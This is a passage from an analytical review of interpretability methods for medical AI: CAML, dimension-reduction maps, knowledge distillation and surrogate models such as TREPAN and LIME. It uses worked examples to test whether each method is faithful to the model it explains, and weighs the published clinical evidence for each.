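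Training separates the two kinds of information by swapping codes. The program takes a diseased scan A and a healthy scan B and builds two new images, G(c_B, s_A) and G(c_A, s_B). The first should look like patient A without the disease, and the second like patient B with it. One part of the network penalises images that don't belong to the intended class, and another those that look artificial. If a sign of disease has stayed in A's individual code, the first image will mix healthy and diseased features and is likely to be penalised. Over many pairs, this pushes signs of disease into the class code. The program also encodes the new images and swaps the class codes back, which should recover the original scans.

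In the 2024 version, the class code has only eight numbers, which leaves little room for irrelevant detail. The individual code has 1,048,576, or 16 times the number of pixels in the image. The method therefore makes the part related to the decision small enough to study, but doesn't compress the scan as a whole.

The codes can also be used to produce counterfactual images, which show how a scan would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. The program moves a patient's class code in small steps towards that of the other class, keeps the individual code fixed, and decodes an image at each step until the classifier's answer changes. A doctor might see the patient's own retina with the lesion gradually fading. Subtracting the last image from the first gives a map of what changed.

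Xie, Chen and colleagues tested these maps by replacing the most strongly highlighted parts of an image with random values and measuring how far the classifier's probability for the correct class fell. A larger fall suggests that the map found what the classifier was using. On retinal scans the average fall was 0.571, compared with 0.513 for LIME, the best of the nine rival methods. On chest X-rays it was 0.917, barely above the best rival's 0.912. They also used a random forest to classify test images from the class codes alone. It was right for 95.6% of retinal scans and 90.9% of chest X-rays, compared with 59.6% and 88.6% using codes from ICAM-reg, an earlier method with a similar aim.

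The team extended its tests of CAML to six kinds of data, including heart tracings and gene profiles. According to SIAT's *Efficient Algorithm Enables Translation of Black-box AI Models* (2026), an announcement by the team's institute, eight dimensions were enough to reproduce the models' decisions with an accuracy loss of about 1% to 3%. Other explainable methods lost about ten times as much accuracy and needed three to ten times as many dimensions.

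This strong result supports the view that the part of a scan that matters for a given diagnosis can be small. But a small loss of accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. Suppose the original classifier gives the right yes-or-no answer for 950 of 1,000 patients, and a model that uses only the eight numbers is right for 930. If the original's 50 errors are all among the other model's 70, the two give different answers for 20 patients. If they have no errors in common, they give different answers for 120. As with feature selection, a small average loss can also fall mainly on a few patients with a rare condition.

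CAML also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four routes, but it is closer to a surrogate than to ordinary dimension reduction because the original classifier can stay in use while the eight dimensions describe its behaviour. Whether CAML describes the classifier or the disease depends on how it is trained. In the 2024 version, the part of the network that checks an image's class can be the black box itself or a separate classifier trained alongside. With a separate classifier, the codes could include signs of disease that the black box ignores.

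SIAT reports that experts who compared explanations without knowing which method had produced them consistently preferred CAML's by a large margin. The announcement does not include the number of experts or the question they answered. Because the experts could not favour a method for its name, their preference is decent evidence that they found CAML's images clearer or more medically plausible.

It is much weaker evidence that the images show what the classifier does, because the experts know the disease, not how the classifier works. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise pneumonia from a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. A faithful counterfactual would remove only the label, but most radiologists would probably prefer an unfaithful one that cleared the lungs. SIAT's finding that the extracted patterns matched established medical knowledge has the same weakness,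 since a match is reassuring only if the patterns come from the classifier. The masking test is more relevant because it measures the classifier's response.

Realism can even make an image less useful for auditing a model. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the best image for this purpose is one close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, which is not necessarily the most realistic example of that class. A generator trained to produce realistic images may change several features that usually occur together in a disease, when changing one would have been enough to alter the classifier's answer. The realistic version is probably better for teaching students what the disease looks like. High ratings for either kind of image are not evidence that doctors make better decisions with it.

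### Distances on two-dimensional maps

Eight dimensions are still too many to draw, so researchers often reduce them to two. They usually use t-SNE or UMAP, which plot each patient as a dot on a flat map, with similar patients close together. *A scoping review of self-supervised representation learning for clinical decision making*, which covers models trained on health records, found t-SNE plots in 12 studies (26%) and UMAP plots in three. Only two studies had tried post hoc methods on the trained models, and much of this literature relies on plots like these as its explanation.

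Such a map can't keep all the distances right. If four patients are all equally different from each other, three of them fit on paper as the corners of an equilateral triangle, but the fourth can't be placed at the same distance from all three. Putting the four at the corners of a square makes the diagonal pairs appear 41% further apart than the pairs along the sides. In eight dimensions, nine patients can all be equally far apart, so a flat map of them must get many more pairs wrong.

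The tools distort different distances. For each pair of patients, t-SNE calculates a similarity p from the full data and a similarity q from the map, and moves the dots to make the sum of p × log(p/q) as small as possible. Separating two close neighbours increases the sum a lot, because p is large and q is small. A pair with a tiny p adds little to the sum directly, so the map is a poor guide to how far apart two distant groups are. The method also adjusts its scale around each patient to give everyone roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which can make a tight group and a loose one look equally spread out. UMAP links each patient to a set of neighbours and arranges the dots so that linked ones attract each other and others repel. It also preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances.

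Biologists who study single cells rely heavily on these maps, but Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Diffusive topology preserving manifold distances for single-cell data analysis* that two-dimensional displays can distort the data. *Random Forest Autoencoders for Guided Representation Learning* (2025) argues that these maps, like PCA, show the dominant structure well but often miss what matters for a particular task. Methods that use the labels to arrange the dots can correct this, but some exaggerate the separation between classes.

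The usual defence of these maps is that they are for finding neighbours and possible groups, which researchers can then check in the original data, and that nobody should read them for distances. *Metric Learning in Histopathological Image Classification* uses UMAP this way, to show which training images lie close to a new tissue image. Its k-nearest neighbours classifier bases its answer on the most similar training images, so a pathologist can look at those images and judge whether they resemble the new one without relying on the map's layout.

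That defence works for a map that helps people look things up, but it is less convincing when the coordinates affect what happens to patients. *Manifold-Informed Cohort Discovery (MICD)* (Dacon, Minard and colleagues, 2026) combines UMAP with clustering by proximity to find people at high risk of coronary heart disease among those recorded as not having it. If the clusters depend on distorted distances, the wrong people may receive a warning. Following the patients over time would show whether those flagged develop the disease more often than the others.

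CAML's users face this problem too, because Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest displaying the class codes with PCA or t-SNE. On their t-SNE maps, the classes form separate groups for both training and test images. The random forest's accuracy is better evidence of that separation, since it doesn't depend on a two-dimensional map. The path from a patient's code to the other class runs through all eight dimensions, so a path that appears to cross an empty region of the map may pass close to the codes of real patients.

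## The case for a simple student trained by a complex teacher

Distillation keeps a model's inputs but replaces the model with a simple student trained on a complex teacher's predictions. Simple models trained directly on outcomes often predict badly. Supporters of distillation argue that a good small tree or score may still exist, but that a few hundred noisy outcomes are too few to find it. The teacher may find the pattern first, and the student can then copy it. Few medical studies have tested this by training the same student twice, once on outcomes and once on the teacher's predictions, and comparing the two on new patients.

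### Compression first, explanation later

Distillation began as a way to save computing power. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted to use large ensembles where storage or processing power was scarce, as in pocket organisers and hearing aids. Their method, model compression, used the ensemble to label unlabelled data and trained a smaller, faster model on the result, usually without a significant loss in performance. The small model didn't need to be interpretable, so it could be a neural network.

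Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) had the same practical aim in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They credited the earlier work and built on it with a different technique, which softens the teacher's predictions before using them as labels. The name "knowledge distillation" comes from their paper.

In the same year, Che and colleagues used the idea for a different purpose, to give clinicians a model they could interpret. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, trace the use of readable models to imitate networks further back, to Craven and Shavlik, who fitted a decision tree to the classes predicted by a network with one hidden layer.

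### Soft targets and temperature

A network that chooses between several diagnoses first calculates a raw score z for each, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Hinton and colleagues' technique divides the scores by a number T, the temperature, before the conversion. The probability of diagnosis i becomes

q_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_k/T))

where k is the number of diagnoses. With T = 1, these are the network's ordinary probabilities. A higher T brings them closer together, as with this invented chest X-ray:

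| Diagnosis | Recorded label | Raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1 | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| Heart failure | 0 | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The recorded label gives only the diagnosis. The ordinary probabilities also show that the teacher ranked heart failure above healthy lungs, but 4.7% and 0.2% are both so small that they barely affect the student's training. At T = 3, the difference between the two is large enough to affect the training.

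The usual loss combines the softened predictions with the recorded labels:

Loss = (1 − α) × H(y, p) + α × T² × H(q, r)

H(a, b) is the cross-entropy, −Σ a_i log(b_i), which is smallest when the probabilities b match the targets a. The recorded label is y, the student's ordinary probabilities are p, the teacher's softened probabilities are q, and the student's probabilities softened with the same T are r. The developer sets α, the weight on the teacher, between 0 and 1. Softening shrinks the second term's effect on training by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² restores it. After training, the developer sets T back to 1.

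For a yes-or-no outcome, the temperature divides the log-odds. At T = 3, risks of 2% and 0.2% become about 21% and 11%, so the loss now penalises a student that gives the two patients the same risk. The softened figures are only training targets and would mislead a doctor who took them for risks. At very high temperatures, the method is close to matching the student's raw scores to the teacher's, as Liu and colleagues did to train their trees. Che and colleagues trained their students without a temperature or the recorded outcomes.

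### Why a predicted risk can be a better label than an outcome

Suppose ten similar patients each have a true risk of death of 20%. On average two die, but about one time in nine none do, and about one time in eight at least four do. A tree trained on outcomes that puts these patients in one leaf may therefore give them a risk of 0% or 40%. If a teacher's predictions for them all lie between 15% and 25%, a tree trained on those predictions will give the leaf a risk close to the true one.

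A single tree bases its estimate on only the ten patients in the leaf. The teacher, a large ensemble or network, learned from the same outcomes, but it can combine evidence from many patients who resemble these ten in different ways, which makes its estimate less noisy.

A short calculation shows where the advantage stops. Let y be a patient's outcome (0 or 1), p the true risk and f the student's prediction. Then, on average over many patients,

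(y − f)² = (p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the noise in the outcomes, and it doesn't depend on the student. With unlimited patients, the student that best fits the outcomes therefore also best fits the true risks, and a teacher could help only if the training procedure had failed to find that student. With few patients, the noise can distort what the student learns, so less noisy labels are useful. But a teacher trained on few patients is also likely to be wrong, and a student fitted only to its predictions will approach the teacher's errors, however much data the developer uses. Fitting the student partly to the recorded outcomes reduces this problem.

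A teacher can also label patients with unknown outcomes, including artificial patients. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, generate artificial cases at random within the range of the real data and record the teacher's prediction for each. They consider 60,000 cases generally sufficient for fewer than 20 continuous variables. A tree can then have thousands of cases in each leaf, even if the original study had only a few hundred patients.

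A teacher's predictions for the patients it was trained on often add little to their recorded outcomes. If the network has memorised those patients, it predicts risks close to 0% or 100%, which are almost the same as the outcomes themselves.

### Choosing a student

A small decision tree is easy to read but crude, because a tree with eight leaves can give only eight different risk estimates. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, trees fitted to a network's raw scores were about 1% to 5% more accurate than trees of the same depth trained directly on the labels. Matching the depth makes this a fair comparison. But the tasks were recognising handwritten digits and predicting the result of Connect-4 games, where the correct answer depends much less on chance than a patient's survival does.

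Soft trees replace each yes-or-no question with a probability of going left, which usually depends on a weighted sum of all the variables. In a tree with two levels of questions, a patient might have an 80% probability of going left at the top. At the second level, the probability of going left might be 60% on the left side and 50% on the right. The four leaves then get weights of 48%, 32%, 10% and 10%. If their risks are 2%, 10%, 20% and 50%, the patient's risk is the weighted average, 11.2%. Because the probabilities change smoothly, developers can train the tree with the same methods as a network and use the distillation loss directly. But every leaf contributes to every patient's risk, so a doctor can't explain the result by following one path.

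In *TNT*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a soft tree on measurements from 569 breast tumours. The soft tree reached a C statistic of 0.962 after learning from a network that reached 0.967. An ordinary tree trained on the diagnoses reached 0.937. The two trees differed in both type and training labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much the teacher contributed.

An additive student sums one curve per variable, sometimes with a few pairwise terms. Developers can fit the curves to the teacher's log-odds, and a doctor can then inspect each curve separately. Such a student cannot fully reproduce a prediction that depends on three variables in combination. Liu and colleagues mention one attempt to distil networks into additive models and boosted trees, but its results were still unpublished and inconclusive in 2018. SHAPoint, the point score that Meirman and colleagues built from XGBoost's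 contributions, is similar to an additive student. A logistic score is simpler because it uses a single weight instead of each curve.

Tree regularisation takes the opposite approach and trains the teacher to be easy to imitate. It judges a network by the decision tree that best approximates its predictions, and in particular by the average number of questions a patient has to answer to reach a leaf. Training minimises

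L + λ × (average number of questions)

where L is the network's ordinary loss and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.30 but needs a tree with 12 questions per patient, while another has a loss of 0.32 and needs four. With λ = 0.005, the totals are 0.36 and 0.34, so the second network wins. The number of questions changes in jumps as the tree changes, which gives ordinary training methods no slope to follow, and the inventors had to approximate it with something smoother. Liu and colleagues report that the method achieved high accuracy at low complexity.

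### Boosted trees for children on ventilators

*Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* remains the standard medical example. Che and colleagues used the records of 398 children with acute respiratory failure at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Each record had 27 fixed variables, such as demographic details and the diagnosis at admission, and 21 that staff recorded on each of the first four days of ventilation. Two of the daily variables were always zero at the start, so dropping those two values left 27 + (21 × 4) − 2 = 109 inputs. About 13% of the values were missing, and the researchers filled them in with averages or the most common value. One task was to predict death within 60 days, and 80 children died in that period. The other was to predict which side of a 14-day cut-off a child's ventilator-free days fell on, a measure that combines survival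 with time off the ventilator.

The teachers were three kinds of neural network. Two took all 109 inputs at once, and one of these first learned to reconstruct records from which some values had been hidden. The third, an LSTM, read only the daily measurements, in order. Che and colleagues then obtained soft targets in two ways:

- In the first pipeline, they took the values from the network's last hidden layer, trained a logistic regression on them to predict the outcomes, and used its probabilities.
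- In the second, they used the network's own probabilities.

Three networks and two pipelines gave six sets of soft targets. For each set, they trained boosted trees on the original inputs, with at most 100 trees and eight leaves per tree. They also trained single trees for comparison. They tested everything with five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times. The C statistics were as follows:

| Model | Labels used in training | Death within 60 days | Ventilator-free days |
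|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Outcomes | 0.597 | 0.602 |
| Logistic regression | Outcomes | 0.689 | 0.760 |
| Boosted trees | Outcomes | 0.723 | 0.763 |
| Best teacher | Outcomes | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Single-tree students | Soft targets | 0.668 to 0.714 | 0.677 to 0.710 |
| Boosted students | Soft targets | 0.738 to 0.779 | 0.719 to 0.786 |

The boosted trees provide the fairest test, because Che and colleagues trained them both with and without a teacher. All six students predicted death better than the boosted trees trained on outcomes, but only three of the six did better on ventilator-free days. Having a teacher seems to have helped in predicting death, while for ventilator-free days the result depended on which teacher the researchers used.

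Even the result for death is uncertain. The standard deviations were near 0.065, larger than the gap of 0.056 between the best student and the boosted trees trained on outcomes. Each test group had about 80 children, of whom about 16 died, so large variation between groups is unsurprising. The models may still have differed consistently on the same children, but the published tables give only each model's own spread. The best student's score of 0.779 was also the highest of six, picked after the results were in. Its teacher scored only 0.746. A student can beat its teacher if imitation smooths away some of the teacher's errors, but with so few deaths, luck is an equally good explanation.

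The single trees appear to gain more, from 0.60 to about 0.70, but the baseline was weak. Che and colleagues let each tree grow until its leaves were pure. In a tree trained on outcomes, this means that the children in each leaf either all died or all survived, so the tree gives every new patient a risk of 0% or 100% and can't rank patients within either group. The students' leaves contained the teachers' probabilities, which differ slightly from child to child, so the students could rank patients much more finely. This alone may explain some of the improvement. A pruned tree trained on outcomes would have been a better comparison, because it would also have given intermediate risks.

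Growing the trees this way also weakens the claim that they are easy to read. If nearly every child has a different soft target, a pure leaf holds only one child, so a student trained on about 318 children could have about 300 leaves. A doctor could still follow one patient's path through the tree, but could hardly understand the whole model.

The boosted students are even harder to read, since one child's risk can depend on 300 questions spread over 100 trees. Che and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble is harder to interpret than a single tree, and they show clinicians the most important tree and a ranking of variables. For the student that predicted death best, the top four variables together accounted for only 13.5% of the total importance, with the rest spread over the other 105. The top few variables and a single tree therefore reveal little about the model.

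Blockeel, Devos and colleagues (2023), in *Decision trees*, take a more generous view. They distinguish between understanding a full model, knowing which variables matter in it, understanding a single prediction, and understanding the reasoning process behind a prediction. They think random forests do well on which variables matter and on the reasoning process. That is fair if the reasoning process means a series of simple tests whose results the model combines. But a clinician who wants to check one child's risk won't work through 300 tests, and post hoc methods such as SHAP can also rank the variables of a neural network. The boosted student therefore gives clinicians little that they couldn't get by keeping the network.

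### Later clinical students

Li and colleagues ran a much larger test of what a teacher adds, using 38,425 intensive care admissions with 22 variables each to predict death. Boosted trees trained on outcomes reached a C statistic of 0.788. Boosted trees trained by a convolutional network reached 0.869, and the network itself reached 0.873.

Their full method, tree-network-tree, adds an initial ensemble of trees that sorts the patients into leaves. The network receives each patient's leaves instead of the original measurements. A final ensemble of boosted soft trees then learns from the network but uses the original variables, so that people can interpret it. This student reached 0.899, close to its teacher's 0.902.

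The gain of 0.081 from distillation alone is surprisingly large. Li and colleagues had about a hundred times as many patients as Che and colleagues, so noise in the outcomes should matter less and a teacher should help less. They also searched for the best balance between soft targets and recorded outcomes for each student, which can favour distillation if the directly trained trees get less tuning. The result is the best evidence for a teacher, but someone should repeat it with equal tuning before relying on its size.

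The final ensemble again needed plots to interpret it, and these showed the predicted risk of death rising with urine output and falling as patients received more oxygen. Li and colleagues call these patterns clinically significant. Doctors would normally expect the opposite patterns, because low urine output is a warning sign and the sickest patients tend to need the most oxygen. The plots may reflect treatment decisions, or an error in the model or its data, and a hospital would need to know which before using the model.

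Lu and Lee tried to combine readability with accuracy in one tree. People are meant to read only the few splits at the top, each chosen from repeated fits to new artificial patients so that it doesn't depend on one random sample. Below these splits, the program grows large subtrees. On data from 481 heart attack patients, the student tree and its teacher, a random forest for survival times, both had a C-index of 0.797, compared with 0.766 for a Cox model, the usual regression for survival data. The C-index is a version of the C statistic for the time until an event.

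The first split separates patients by whether they had cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood, and the second by whether they are younger than 67. By Lu and Lee's own measure, the five readable splits account for 93.5% of what the tree explains, but the C-index of 0.797 is for the whole tree, including its subtrees. A doctor who uses only the readable part is using a different model, which may predict less well.

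Lu and Lee compared the heart attack student with the Cox model, but not with a survival tree trained directly on the patient data. They did include a directly trained tree in an example about Boston house prices, where the mean squared error was 24.9 for that tree, 14.9 for the student and 10.9 for the forest. That student also had large subtrees, so the gap doesn't show how much a teacher would improve a tree small enough to read.

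Artificial patients can also produce splits that apply to few real patients. One branch of the heart attack tree contained only four of the 481 patients, and Lu and Lee removed it. They advise checking how many real patients support each split, which is sensible because the teacher's predictions for unusual combinations of findings may be little more than guesses.

*Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation Prediction in Patients with CIED* (Lan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a score that is closer to what a clinic could use. It estimates the risk that a patient with a new pacemaker will develop symptomless episodes of atrial fibrillation. The researchers trained a deep network on 27 routine variables from 124 patients, 39 of whom had such episodes within a year. They picked the ten variables with the largest SHAP contributions and trained a logistic regression on them to imitate the network.

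The student reached a C statistic of 0.882 on one-fifth of the patients, compared with 0.891 for the network. But the network had done best on this fold, and it averaged 0.837 across all five. Both then reached 0.788 on 35 new, prospectively enrolled patients. Lan and colleagues call this external validation, although the patients came from the same hospital. Only ten of them had the arrhythmia, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.97. The group is too small to show whether the student is as good as the network, or whether either is much use.

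The study also doesn't show that the student needed a teacher. Logistic regression with all 27 variables averaged 0.740 in cross-validation, but Lan and colleagues give no result for a ten-variable regression trained directly on outcomes. With 39 cases, dropping 17 of the 27 variables might have improved the regression even without a teacher.

Doctors can at least see what is odd about the formula. A man with hypertension, no coronary disease and roughly average measurements gets a predicted risk of about 12%. A woman with the same findings gets 46%. If the man's left atrium measured two millimetres wider, his predicted risk would double to 24%, and two people measuring the same heart could well differ by two millimetres. Hypertension and coronary disease both lower the score, although doctors usually regard them as risk factors for atrial fibrillation. In these 124 patients, both were less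 common among those who developed the arrhythmia, but neither difference was statistically significant. The formula may be reproducing a chance pattern that the network learned from these patients.

The student may also overestimate risk, because it was trained on the predictions of a network whose training data Lan and colleagues had balanced by adding artificial patients with the arrhythmia. This kind of balancing tends to raise predicted risks. Refitting the ten weights to real outcomes, or at least recalibrating the final risk, would be a simple precaution.

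### Smaller networks are still networks

Some researchers use distillation to make a network smaller and describe the result as more transparent. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Approach to Enhance Transparency of Classifier Models*, distilled DenseNet121, a large image network, into one with five convolutional layers. For each layer, they averaged the outputs of all its filters into a single map showing which parts of the image produced the strongest response.

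Five maps are easier to inspect than more than a hundred, but a bright area shows only where a layer responded, not what it detected or how the next layer used it. On brain scans, the map for the last layer covered most of the image, including the tumour. Jiang and colleagues also applied two post hoc methods, SHAP and Grad-CAM, to the small network. Grad-CAM highlights the regions that most increased the score for a diagnosis. The smaller network still needed these methods, but it made them faster, cutting the time for a SHAP explanation from about 68 seconds to 16.

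The student was right for 97.5% of brain scans, compared with 98.8% for the teacher, and the two were almost level on scans for Alzheimer's disease. On photographs of the retina, however, the student's accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 98.4% for the teacher, so it made about four times as many errors. The 93.5% came from the best of six combinations of temperature and weight, judged on the test images, and the worst reached 86.8%. Jiang and colleagues did not report results for a five-layer network trained without the teacher, so the benefit of distillation is unknown here too.

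In *Efficient and explainable histopathology for cancer detection*, Ahmad, Arif and colleagues (2026) used two large networks to train a small one to recognise stomach cancer in tissue images. On the largest images, the student was right 98.3% of the time, as often as the better of its teachers. Students with only one teacher reached at most 97.0%. This suggests that a second teacher helped, but the comparison included no student trained on the labels alone, so it doesn't show whether one teacher was better than none.

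The student is more than thirty times smaller than the larger teacher, which helps a laboratory with modest computers. It still has 738,658 parameters, while Zhu and colleagues' point scores have at most 82. Ahmad and colleagues explained the student's decisions with integrated gradients, which produce a heatmap by measuring how the prediction responds as the image gradually appears from a blank background. A pathologist can check whether the highlighted areas contain suspicious cells, but could do the same with a heatmap from either teacher.

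## The case for describing the complex model with an approximation

One way to explain a complex model without replacing it is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its predictions. Supporters accept that complex models often predict best, and they don't want patients to get worse predictions for the sake of an explanation. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, propose fitting a decision tree to the complex model's predictions and looking for faults in the tree. The hospital then deploys the complex model "so that performance is not sacrificed". If the tree is a good enough approximation, they argue, the complex model's faults should show up in it.

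Fitting a surrogate requires only the ability to run the complex model on chosen inputs, so a hospital could examine a model whose maker keeps the code secret. The hospital could also fit a small decision tree for its doctors and a larger one for its statisticians without changing any patient's predicted risk.

Jin and colleagues also favour keeping the accurate model, and they count LIME among the methods that explain it well without reducing its performance. But they concede that any simple explanation of a truly complex model is "inherently unfaithful" to it. The case for surrogates therefore depends on how much the simple model gets wrong and whether those errors matter for what the reader wants to know.

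### Growing a tree from a network's answers

An ordinary decision tree has fewer patients to learn from after each question. If 303 patients pass through four questions that each divide them evenly, only about 19 remain in each branch, too few to choose the next question reliably. A surrogate tree, like Lu and Lee's student tree, can avoid this problem by learning from invented patients.

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), was an early program that used this advantage. In each branch, it invents patients who meet all the earlier conditions, runs the network on them, and chooses the next question using at least 1,000 cases. To decide which leaf to split next, it gives each one a score:

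Score = share of patients who reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity in the leaf)

A leaf with 40% of the patients and 95% agreement with the network scores 0.02. A second leaf with 10% of the patients and 70% agreement scores 0.03, so TREPAN splits the second leaf first. TREPAN's questions can take the form "at least two of these three findings", which doctors know from diagnostic criteria.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, including one of 303 patients with suspected heart disease. On the heart disease data, the network was right for 84.5% of test patients and TREPAN's tree for 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. The tree had about 12 questions, so a doctor could read all of it.

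The same experiment also supports distillation. A tree that used the same kind of questions but was trained on the recorded diagnoses was right for 74.6% of the patients, about seven percentage points below TREPAN's tree.

TREPAN's invented patients are its main weakness. The program draws each variable separately, so it can give a 35-year-old the heart rate and blood pressure of someone much older. The tree may then use some of its few questions to imitate the network's behaviour for people who don't exist. Craven and Shavlik measured the 94.1% agreement on real patients, so the invented ones don't inflate it.

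### Active sampling and a weak diabetes model

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) uses somewhat more realistic invented patients. Its program describes the training data as a mixture of several groups, each with its own average and spread for every variable. One group might be older, with higher blood pressure and more prescriptions. The program then draws new patients from this mixture and labels them with the complex model's predictions.

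They call their method active sampling because it draws patients for the branch that the program is about to split. Born-again trees, an older method from 1996, draw patients from the whole population and discard those who don't belong in the branch. If half the patients pass each of five questions, only one in 32 reaches the branch, so 1,000 useful cases take about 32,000 draws. If only one in ten passes each question, 1,000 useful cases take 100 million draws. Active sampling avoids this by restricting each variable to the range that the earlier questions allow. TREPAN had already generated patients branch by branch, but Bastani and colleagues did not compare their method with it.

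They proved that, with enough samples, the tree converges to the one that the same splitting procedure would produce with unlimited data. This removes the effect of chance in the sampling, but it doesn't guarantee high fidelity, because a tree of 31 nodes may be too small to imitate a forest of hundreds of trees, however many patients the program generates.

To see how quickly the trees become stable as the sample grows, they extracted ten from the same complex model and counted how often two trees had the same variable and cut-off at the same place. With 20,000 samples, 67% of the nodes matched under active sampling, compared with 25% for born-again trees. With 2,000 samples, the figures were 52% and 22%. Active sampling produced clearly more stable trees, but even with 20,000 samples a third of the nodes differed between trees describing the same model, and a doctor who sees only one tree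 can't tell which nodes those are.

The complex model in this test was a random forest that classified patients as having a high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. It used 384 variables, mostly diagnosis codes and prescriptions, from 578 patients of one healthcare provider. Its F1 score was only 0.24. This score combines correct alarms (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed cases (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

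A perfect model scores 1. Only 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, and in a test group with that share, a program that flagged everyone would score 0.21. The forest was therefore barely better than no model. At every size tested, the extracted trees imitated the forest better than ordinary or born-again trees did, but a hospital would have had little reason to keep using this forest. The example shows that the method can describe a complex model, but it doesn't show whether keeping that model benefits patients.

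Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could read the result. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two descriptions of the forest, a 31-node tree and a list of if-then rules. The students answered five questions about each, such as which smokers a hospital should help to quit in order to reduce diabetes. They answered more accurately with the tree, even though it was longer. When asked which part of the description applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the rule list, where a rule applies only if no earlier rule does.

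The students' understanding of the tree would be useless if the tree misdescribed the forest, so Bastani and colleagues checked four of the five answers against the forest. All four of the tree's answers matched the forest, as did three of the rule list's. This is a sensible check that few studies of explanations include. However, the students were not clinicians, and they answered questions about a diagram rather than making decisions about patients.

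### Faults that a tree can reveal

The strongest evidence for global surrogates is an odd pattern in the diabetes tree. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients diagnosed with them had recently seen a doctor, who may also have advised them on how to avoid diabetes.

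The data fitted this explanation, since patients in this group with no previous visit had a significantly higher risk than those with one. A clinic that stopped preventive care for patients because the forest labelled them low-risk might withdraw the care that had lowered their risk. None of the diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential variables, so a standard ranking would not have revealed the problem. Abdominal pain, for example, had a very weak positive correlation with high risk across all patients but a negative one in this group.

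In an earlier paper, Bastani and colleagues tested whether a tree would reveal a deliberate mistake. They trained a forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and included the time until it returned among the inputs, which reveals the answer. They extracted a seven-node tree from each of ten versions of the forest. The invalid variable appeared in all ten trees, and at the top of six. Anyone who read the list of inputs could also have found this mistake, but the trees showed that the forest relied on the variable.

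A small tree can also miss an input that affects the complex model's predictions. The same paper trained ten forests to predict students' grades, with gender as one of the inputs. Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees. Changing a student's gender shifted the predicted grade by an average of 0.49 points out of 20 in those seven forests, and by 0.25 points in the three whose trees didn't include gender. An auditor can learn something about the complex model from finding race or sex in a surrogate, but can't conclude from their absence that the model ignores them.

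A simple model must also imitate the complex one to reveal anything about it, and some so-called surrogates don't. Karim, Shajalal and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Black-box Machine Learning Models for High Dimensional Datasets*, trained a deep network on data with up to 20,531 variables and used it to find the most important ones. They then trained simpler models on those variables and called them surrogates, but their algorithm fits these models to the true labels, not to the network's predictions. This is feature selection with the help of a black box, and although the simpler models may predict well, nothing in their training makes them behave like the network.

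### LIME and the size of a neighbourhood

A local surrogate has an easier task, because it only has to describe the complex model near one patient. Even a complicated curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. The usual choice is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, give the formula behind it. After running the complex model f on artificial patients, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

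Σ π(x′) × (f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g)

Here x′ is an artificial patient and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of variables in g. The weight π(x′) is often e^(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between x′ and the real patient. The developer sets σ, the width of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, an artificial patient at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 3 gets 0.0001. With σ = 3, the weights are 0.89 and 0.37.

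The choice of width can change the explanation completely. Suppose a model's predicted log-odds of death depend on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The log-odds are −3 up to a lactate of 2 mmol/L, rise steadily to −1 at 4, and stay there. The patient's lactate is 4.5. If all the artificial patients have values between 4.2 and 4.8, the complex model predicts −1 for all of them, so LIME's line is flat and lactate gets a weight of zero.

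A wider neighbourhood includes the part of the curve that rises. To keep the sums simple, take five artificial patients with equal weights:

| Lactate (mmol/L) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from the complex model | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Log-odds from the fitted line | −2.6 | −2.1 | −1.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |

The line now rises by 0.33 for each mmol/L. A doctor could take the zero slope to mean that lactate is irrelevant to this patient, although the predicted risk would be 5% instead of 27% if lactate were 2. Or they could take the positive slope to mean that a fall from 4.5 to 4.1 would lower the predicted risk, which it wouldn't. The line also gives this patient a risk of 17%, while the model predicts 27%.

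The narrow neighbourhood shows what a small change would do, while the wide one gives a rough comparison with other patients, so neither width is the correct one. A doctor who sees only a bar labelled "lactate" doesn't know which of the two it shows.

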